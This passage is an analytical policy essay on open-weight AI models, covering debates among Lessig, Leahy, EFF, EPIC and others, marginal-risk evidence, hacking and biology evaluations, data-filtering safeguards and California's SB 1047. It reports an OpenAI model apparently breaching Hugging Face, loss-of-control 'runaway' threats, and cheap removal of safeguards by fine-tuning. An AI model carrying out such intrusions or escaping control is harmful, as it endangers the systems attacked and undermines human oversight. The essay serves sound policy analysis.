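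Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made a more detailed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, whether it is meant to save people or destroy them. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to stop models from spreading, because they think trying to stop the spread would concentrate power.

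The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick, who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright suits over AI, is harder to classify. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) dismisses most media forecasts as the "Skynet fallacy", after the malevolent computer network in the Terminator films. But he recalls writing in 2024 that an AI catastrophe was much more likely to come from failed alignment, where the system does not do what people intended. He says that prediction is now, in some sense, "ripening". EFF's remark about "sci-fi scenarios" leaves little room for people who, like him, are impatient with stories about evil machines but still expect a disaster.

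### Should developers publish the most capable weights?

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, is probably the hardest dissenter for openness advocates to dismiss. He founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, and has sat on the boards of EFF and the Free Software Foundation. In July 2024 he wrote in The Economist that whatever people can learn from model weights must be weighed against the risk of misuse, and that "at some point, that risk is clearly too great" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*, 2024).

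Lessig, interviewed by Transformer while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, compared open weights to a free bomb that people may not be able to defuse. He thought the models available then were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but he worried about later ones. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that open source has historically been the more secure way to develop technology. Lessig called that kind of reasoning "obviously fallacious" and pointed out that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb.

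His comparison to nuclear weapons goes too far for hacking, because open models, unlike those weapons, can help defenders clean up after an attack. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the July attack. The comparison fits better where defenders gain little from having the same tool as the attacker, as with an engineered virus.

Lessig also challenged one of open source's oldest customs, the usual licence clause disclaiming liability for harm the program causes. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) accepted such disclaimers for ordinary economic losses but not for mass casualties, where he thought software developers owed the same reasonable care as everyone else. He supported SB 1047 partly for that reason, and insisted that nothing in it would restrict access to open models.

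Many developers did not believe Lessig, who was describing the bill as written. Jeremy Howard's research lab, Answer.AI, was worried about how the bill might be changed or interpreted. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (June 2024), it argued that the bill as written would cover hardly any large models, but would block the development of large open models entirely if it were amended or interpreted to cover them.

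He does not want to end open AI. He told Transformer that the developing world would get access to AI only through open projects, and he listed work that might ease his worries, including safeguards that users cannot remove and kill switches built into chips. The Free Software Foundation would presumably oppose such chips, since its campaigns manager distrusts any switch the user doesn't control.

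In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Lessig praised China's open models for helping to prevent a few firms or a single country from controlling AI's future. According to The Star's *Competition alone won’t secure the future of AI* (2026), he added that "open access alone is not enough" and called for international governance. This is compatible with his earlier position, since he had objected only to publishing models above some level of capability. He has been much less clear about how a legislator would recognise that level than about its existence.

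Connor Leahy has moved much further from openness. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, an online group that aimed to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. In 2021 he told VentureBeat that such models would become cheap whether or not his group released one, and that releasing one would at least let academics study it, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

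An early EleutherAI blog post estimated that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and noted that many well-funded groups were already building similar models. It concluded that trying to keep the technology from the worst people was "futile" and that the best response was to help everyone else study it.

This argument was about safety, and it was reasonable for GPT-3. It depends on dangerous people being able to get something similar elsewhere, so it is much less convincing for a model that would give an amateur abilities that only well-funded groups had before.

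Leahy left to run Conjecture, an alignment company that kept its work closed, as Clearer Thinking noted when it interviewed him in June 2023. He led the company until 2026. He is now US executive director of ControlAI, according to its page *Connor Leahy*. The group campaigns for governments to address the threat from superintelligence, and he discussed on a Modern CTO podcast why banning superintelligence outright might be the safest course. Gao, his co-founder, works at OpenAI and is the researcher who said that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

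EleutherAI kept publishing models without dismissing Leahy's worries. Its stated aims include research on the alignment of open models, and it wants more than "a handful of companies" to be able to study them. Biderman, its director, told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models.

In August 2024 EleutherAI joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in a letter to SB 1047's author (Mozilla, 2024). They said they supported the goal of responsible AI development and were "strong proponents of effective AI regulation", but believed the bill would harm open-source research. They also applauded the bill's plan for a public computing service. Leahy and his former colleagues at EleutherAI both want people to understand these systems well enough to control them. They disagree about whether the research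 made possible by open weights justifies the danger of giving everyone access to them.

### Is the state or the company the greater threat?

EFF worries most about the state. In his June testimony, Guariglia gave the example of a language model that infers which mosque someone attends from their visits to the mosque's website, social media activity and phone location. He argued that many protections had depended on how much work it used to take to follow one person.

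Mozilla, at least in the fight over SB 1047, was more worried about companies. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (August 2024), it described AI as increasingly "closed and consolidated in the hands of a few large, tech companies" and feared that the bill would make this worse. Lessig saw the same companies lobbying against the bill and concluded that they wanted safety to remain optional. Both could point to real behaviour. Large companies may dislike a rule and still cope with it better than a university lab would.

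The more important division is over what a group expects a new law to do. FIRE and EFF have spent much of their time defending speakers and programmers against governments, so they tend to ask first how officials could abuse a law. FIRE treats even a disclosure requirement as possible compelled speech. EPIC and consumer groups such as Public Knowledge focus more on companies that exploit personal data or market power, and they often see the lack of a law as the problem. Public Knowledge has argued for years that the United States needs a specialist agency to regulate digital platforms.

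Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC and its director, Alan Butler, opposed every attempt by the Trump administration that year to override state AI laws. EPIC called the White House's March proposal for a national standard "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In July it told the Federal Trade Commission that the agency had no authority to displace state law.

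In May, Colorado's governor signed a law that replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and relies mainly on notices. EPIC criticized the new law for removing "many important safety and testing requirements". A free-speech group might object to the notice requirements that remained.

EPIC is still wary of the government. The Supreme Court cited a brief by Butler in Riley v. California, its unanimous 2014 decision that police generally need a warrant to search a mobile phone. EFF accepts some regulation. Guariglia said that when the military tries to override companies' guardrails, "it is up to Congress to step in". He wanted more government transparency partly so that Congress could pass targeted laws on "true AI risks" without restricting people's freedom to use the tools.

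EPIC's enthusiasm for regulation does not necessarily mean that it agrees with safety advocates about catastrophe. Colorado's original act mainly addressed discrimination by companies that use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing or loans, and a test for bias in hiring will not show whether a model can design a pathogen. EPIC and Encode can still oppose federal preemption together, because each has state laws it wants to keep. A group like FIRE would be a more natural ally against an official who wants to decide what a chatbot may say.

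### Did 2026 change anyone's mind?

Bengio, Lessig and Leahy all held broadly their current positions before 2026. Lessig was using stronger language by the spring of that year, when he told Harvard Law School (2026) that "we don’t know how to control them — or even if we can". He distinguished "bad man" threats, in which someone uses AI for terrible ends, from the "runaway threat" of systems that escape control. Restricting open weights mainly addresses "bad man" threats, since a closed laboratory can also lose control of a model.

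Many people saw OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that July as confirmation of what they already believed, though it should have been a good test of their views. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in a statement published in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the incident "proves a point we've long believed" and that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively". Butterick, writing in September, thought his 2024 prediction was coming true.

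ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Delangue wanted OpenAI to disclose more about its own failure. Mugglehead's *Hugging Face CEO demands transparency after OpenAI AI agent hack* reported that he also wanted OpenAI to give $100 million worth of computing to researchers working on cyber defence. Two years earlier, his company had complained about the burdens SB 1047 would put on developers. His call for a closed developer to disclose more brings him closer to safety advocates on transparency, but asking one company for information is much weaker than supporting a law that compels it.

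The breach also gave openness advocates a new lobbying argument. Over 40 organisations, most of them companies, joined Nvidia's new Open Secure AI Alliance and promised to build open security tools. Platformer reported that the alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. But it considered the alliance mostly an effort to prevent limits on open models. Platformer also said that the Trump administration had made the two companies restrict their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. If so, the government is partly to blame for Hugging Face's difficulty, which strengthens EFF's complaint that badly designed controls hurt defenders.

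Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised on 3 September that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia the previous year because its founders wanted to stay independent. Delangue denied that he had changed his position. He called much of the earlier reporting "quite far from the reality", according to Channel Insider's *Nvidia Buys Hugging Face in $12.9 Billion AI Deal*.

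The companies have not completed the sale. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reported in November that they were expected to do so in the first half of 2027 and that the Justice Department had opened a competition investigation. By then Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, so others will have to keep his promises. Delangue wrote on 12 November that Hugging Face would "keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever".

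Nothing in these statements suggests that the breach or the sale has softened his support for open models. The sale gives outsiders a reason to discount what he says about regulation, because Nvidia sells more chips when open models are popular. But he held much the same view when Hugging Face was independent.

In June, before the Hugging Face breach, EFF accepted that limited regulation might be justified. In September, it welcomed California's discussion of new controls. EFF's position may have moved slightly, but the warmer tone may be unrelated to the breach, because the June statement was about a federal order that EFF considered arbitrary and the September one about a state asking for advice.

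EPIC campaigned against preemption both before and after the breach, with no apparent change in its argument. FIRE is hard to judge on this evidence because its main arguments are about chatbots' words and compelled disclosure, and an AI agent breaking into a server has little bearing on either.

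## How much danger open release adds

Many of these disagreements depend partly on the factual question of how much an open-weight model adds to what an attacker could do without it. If it adds almost nothing, it matters much less that nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. The 25 people who wrote the paper included staff from EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta, CDT and the Open Source Initiative, so openness groups had a large part in shaping this definition. Dawn Song, who later backed the 2026 statement on pacing AI research, was also among the 25.

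The framework has six steps, which Basdevant and François list in order. Suppose the misuse is a criminal gang breaking into a hospital's network to demand a ransom. The analysis would go roughly like this:

1. Specify the threat. A gang with modest technical skill downloads a model and uses it to look for a way into the network of a mid-sized hospital.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Gangs attacked hospitals before language models existed, and today they could try a closed model instead.
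3. List the existing defences. The hospital patches its software and keeps backups. The developer of a closed model can also notice the gang and close its account, but this protection disappears if the gang runs a model on its own machine.
4. Show what the open model adds. This means comparing how far the gang gets with the open model, with a closed model and with neither.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. The hospital can use the same model to find its own weak points, but it may take months to fix them.
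6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how skilled the gang is.

Most studies fall short at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most past research had not clearly measured marginal risk. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's criteria for testing suited to open release, and most met none.

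Records of real crimes don't show how much danger open release adds. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. But OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own servers and publish what they find. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly because it runs a closed system. Nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own computer in the same way, so open models would appear less often in these records even if criminals used both equally.

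The framework has two weaknesses. It covers only intentional misuse, so it leaves out accidents and loss of control. It also judges each release against whatever is already available, so the baseline can rise over time. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Transformer objected that this standard keeps shifting. If ten successive releases each add 10% to some risk, no single one looks alarming, but together they multiply it by about 2.6.

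### Official conclusions since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had received MIRI's warning, published its report on open weights in July 2024. NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach and concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting open weights at the time, or to rule out restrictions in the future. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

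That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, though they expected this to change as models and defences changed. By 2026 some official bodies sounded more worried. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing the weights of a highly capable hacking model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute still described the benefits of open weights as real and did not call for a ban.

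American practice remains close to NTIA's advice. CAISI tests prominent open models after release, and according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open models so far. The last part of NTIA's plan is difficult to carry out, because if CAISI finds a serious danger in a Chinese model that people have already downloaded, the government can warn hospitals and software companies but cannot withdraw the model.

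### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in the period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

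This rule favors open models, because they can count as having caught up while still scoring slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

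GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open model at the time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 75% on a public set of software repairs, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs into other languages, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. The public test alone would have made the two models look nearly equal.

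Catastrophic risk depends less on a model's general ability than on particular dangerous skills, such as hacking. In the first of two hacking tests, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were ones a data analyst might manage, and the eight hardest usually need more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty.

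The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full run cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for either Claude model. The simulated network had no staff or security software defending it, so a real hospital with good defences would be harder to attack. On the other hand, AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models.

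Later tests were less favorable to open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation. Kimi K3, which had come within three points of the best closed model on a general index, beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but was far behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of research summaries, reports that in October GLM-5.3 had the best open score on a separate index of hacking ability but was six to seven months behind.

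| Measurement | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, general ability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
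| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability had grown slightly from an earlier average of three months. The safest estimate is probably between four and eight months, which agrees with the range for general ability in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

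These figures may also understate how useful an open model is to an attacker. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks from known software flaws. So the gang in the example has to choose between a stronger model that may block its requests or report it and a weaker one that mostly complies. The weaker model could already be more useful for some jobs.

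### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus not known to cause disease.

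Half the participants could search the internet but not use AI. The other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

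This result gives some support to people who think the danger is exaggerated, because models that beat experts on written tests gave novices no clear advantage in the lab. But the trial was too small for its main result to settle much. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With completion this rare, a new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled completion rate.

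After the trial, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a worrying amount of help, but it makes a tenfold increase very unlikely. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not test how much AI helps a trained biologist.

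The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to today's best closed models, but it may be a better guide to open ones. The strongest model participants used was GPT-5, which became available only about six weeks into the eight-week trial and scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. If skill in biology roughly follows general ability, then by that spring anyone could download, for free, a model at least as helpful as those in the trial. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

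### Safeguards meant to survive modification

The two sides would have much less to argue about if developers could permanently remove a dangerous ability before release. The most promising approach is to keep the relevant knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. An openness group, EleutherAI, collaborated on the research with a government security institute, AISI, and with Oxford. EleutherAI's director, Biderman, was one of the researchers.

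The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might contain hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier during the last phase of training to put harmless documents back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The researchers then asked the models about harmless subjects related to bioweapons.

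The filtered models did badly on those questions but matched an unfiltered model on everything else. They also resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps, on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the best of the older methods.

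The approach also failed to stop a model from using a fact it had never learned if a person or search tool supplied it. Adding an older safeguard helped with that problem, but no combination of defences withstood different kinds of attack used together. Teaching the models false biology brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone able to run 100 could cheaply run thousands. They think an attacker's main obstacle is finding good training material. The research dataset and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble. If so, filtering would hinder an amateur more than it would hinder a government or a well-funded group.

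The results also may not apply to frontier models. By the formula for training compute, each of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/1,700 as much as Meta's largest Llama 3. A much larger model might infer the filtered-out facts from the biology left in its training data. And filtering looks less suitable for hacking, where the evidence of danger is strongest, because breaking into software takes much of the same knowledge as writing it.

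### Evidence of benefit

The best-documented defensive benefit of open release is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July breach. Safeguards on two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, had hindered its work, according to CBS News. Anthropic could also have solved the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, so the benefit of open release depends partly on how well closed developers serve defenders.

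Delangue has argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. One of Epoch AI's October reports supports his point about speed. GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A closed model might have done the same, so this shows that the danger is real but not how much openness adds to it.

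Some research needs model weights. AISI says that part of its work on understanding models depends on them, and O'Brien and colleagues needed full control of the models to test whether their safeguards would withstand retraining. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so American officials could examine a Chinese model without sending any prompts to its developer. Nobody seems to have measured these benefits against a baseline either. Openness advocates who demand evidence of the harm that open release adds should accept the same demand about its benefits, and ask how much of this work researchers could have done with special access to closed models.

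### Why a short lag supports either side

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, so a shorter lag gives them less time. If an open model can match today's closed frontier in four months and a hospital needs six months to fix its systems, the hospital will be exposed for two months. Safety advocates conclude that developers should not publish the weights of models with serious hacking ability until defenders are ready.

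Openness advocates can conclude from the same four-month figure that restrictions achieve little, because if an American company withholds a model, a Chinese model of similar ability will soon be available anyway. American defenders and researchers would then have lost a domestic alternative. These advocates would rather spend the time and money on defence.

Safety advocates compare a world in which every developer withholds dangerous weights with one in which some publish them, while openness advocates ask what changes if one developer or country holds back and others continue. Both can be right, because the first model at a given level of ability may add a lot of danger, while the tenth adds little. That suggests putting the strictest tests on any release that would noticeably raise the dangerous abilities available to the public, and mostly leaving alone later models of similar ability.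 American law could apply such a rule only to developers within its reach, so the rule would do little if the first model came from China.

A larger laboratory trial could change minds on both sides. If novices with a current open model and no working safeguards completed the dangerous stages several times as often as novices with only the internet, it would be hard to keep arguing that the marginal risk of biological misuse is small. If the trial found little or no effect and could rule out a large one, safety advocates would have a much weaker case for restricting models at that level. They would also have reason to worry less if a safeguard on a frontier-sized model withstood a long attack by independent experts.

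Events may test how much danger open release adds in hacking. AISI saw an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would bring open models to that level between August and November, and Epoch AI's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 close to it. If serious attacks do not increase over the following year, the openness side will have a strong argument. If they do, investigators will need to find out which models the attackers used, which will be hard when the evidence is on the attackers' own machines.

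No such result would settle the question for everyone. MIRI doubts that any test can rule out hidden abilities, so a trial that found little danger would only partly reassure it. Farough's case for the Free Software Foundation rests on who controls a person's computer, so he could hold to it even if the measured danger were high.

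## What California's SB 1047 required and why openness groups opposed it

California had to decide how to treat open-weight models before most of this evidence existed. In early 2024 Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the developers of the largest models. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode (then called Encode Justice). Wiener amended the bill so often that its supporters and critics were sometimes describing different versions of it.

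### The bill that reached the governor

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. The compute threshold was roughly ten times the level of the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which would rise only with inflation. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

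Most of the duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. In a rough legal version of the marginal-risk test, the definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled.

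Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from modified versions. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the state attorney general the full text on request. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

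The bill's strictest provision barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill also required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Only the attorney general could sue over the safety rules. The final text allowed an injunction or damages for any violation, although Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that amendments had left only injunctions, and only after a catastrophe. Fines for breaking the rules applied only if the violation harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute and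 later ones 30%, so the maximums were at least $10 million and $30 million. The bill also voided contract terms that waived or shifted this liability, so the disclaimer in an ordinary open-source licence would not have protected a covered developer.

Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers could report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, even if the company had broken no law. The developer could not retaliate and had to offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on any investigation.

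### What the amendments changed

The Assembly committee rewrote much of the bill in June, and Wiener made further concessions in August. The committee's marked-up text and the final bill show the main changes:

| | Text of 5 June | Committee version, 18 June | Final text, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for models certified as harmless | Yes | Abolished | None |
| Standard for preventing harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
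| Penalty for false certification | Criminal (perjury) | Criminal (perjury) | Civil only |
| When a fine-tuner takes over responsibility | Above 25% of the original compute | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves state rules |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate required before release from 2028 | Yearly from 2026, with no certificate |

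The exemption had let developers avoid most duties by showing that a model had no hazardous capability, but they had to decide this before training the model, when there was nothing to test. Abolishing the exemption removed this contradiction but put every covered model under the full set of duties.

Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the August amendments removed the perjury penalty, set a new standard of care and eliminated the Frontier Model Division, among other changes. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* says many of that month's amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then cautiously favoured the bill.

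### Who was objecting

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March. Its official position was "support if amended", but it wanted the bill to concentrate on CalCompute, a proposed public computing service, which would have removed most of what safety advocates wanted. But EFF also called risk assessment by developers "good practice" that "should be standard".

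Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent their joint letter on 8 August, after the AI Alliance had published its statement against an earlier draft of the bill. The Alliance is harder to classify than the other groups because it represents large companies such as IBM and Meta as well as universities and open-source developers.

Investors and business groups made similar arguments about open source. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to Wiener on 2 August. The firm correctly noted that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, which the August amendments added. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This was wrong, because the duties fell on developers, and a small modification did not make someone a developer. The firm further claimed that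 at least three existing models exceeded the 3 × 10²⁵ threshold, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model existed.

Errors like these made it easy for the bill's sponsors to treat all opponents as misinformed. The openness groups' letters also had problems, but they deserved a separate answer.

### Answering for other people's modifications

All three openness letters objected that developers would be responsible for things they could not control. EFF, using an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that a phishing email is just an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model can refuse to write phishing emails only if it refuses to write any emails. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

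The early text of SB 1047 gave openness groups good reason to worry. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a model counted as having a hazardous capability even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning or other modification. The AI Alliance pointed out that such changes could add almost anything to a model.

The word-processor comparison was weaker by August. Since June, the bill had excluded harm from publicly accessible information, and a word processor gives a criminal no more help than a pen would. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* added that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the same harm without the developer's help.

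Sunny Gandhi of Encode gave the sponsors' main reply in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter to members of Congress who opposed the bill. Gandhi wrote that if another developer spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model, that developer would become responsible for its safety. This was slightly simplified, because responsibility would pass only if the fine-tuning also used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100.

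The reply also covered the less important cases, since few people spend $10 million on fine-tuning and removing a model's safeguards costs far less. The Assembly committee had noticed the problem in June. It cited OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion, about 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer would remain responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the compute needed for the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range.

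The August amendments made this duty more realistic by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". A developer now had to take the precautions a sensible company would take, rather than give assurances about every derivative. But a sensible company would know that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so it would have to judge the release as if the safeguards were not there. A model that was legal to offer as a hosted service might therefore be illegal to release with open weights.

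The amendments only partly met this objection. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk could restrict open models, contrary to Lessig's claim that nothing in the bill would. But the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* overstated the effect when it called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. A developer could still publish a very large model if tests gave no good reason to expect critical harm. Better drafting could not have resolved the remaining disagreement, which was about whether anyone should publish a model that is safe only while its safeguards hold.

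### Shutting down copies

The AI Alliance also objected that the bill required a way to halt a model "and all derivative models", which is impossible once strangers have downloaded the weights. The Alliance was describing a draft from before June. By 5 June the requirement covered only copies on computers controlled by the original developer or by a company that operated a large computing cluster.

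That wording still left some doubt about an open model running in a rented data centre. Another clause exempted models released under a standard, non-negotiated licence, which would cover most open releases, but it was so convoluted that the California Chamber of Commerce complained. The committee replaced that clause with a plainer rule that covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the final bill applied the same limit to the covered model itself.

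The sponsors' summary then stated explicitly that developers did not have to shut down released copies held by other people. This fully answered the objection, but Andreessen Horowitz still listed a "kill switch" among the bill's faults in August.

The AI Alliance had asked for three changes if the bill kept its basic structure. Wiener mostly granted one by limiting the shutdown duty to what developers control. The Alliance also wanted an exemption made easier to use, but the committee abolished that exemption. The Alliance did not get the special exceptions it wanted for open source, although the final bill reserved a seat on the new board for a member of the open-source community.

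### Vague standards, changing thresholds and customer records

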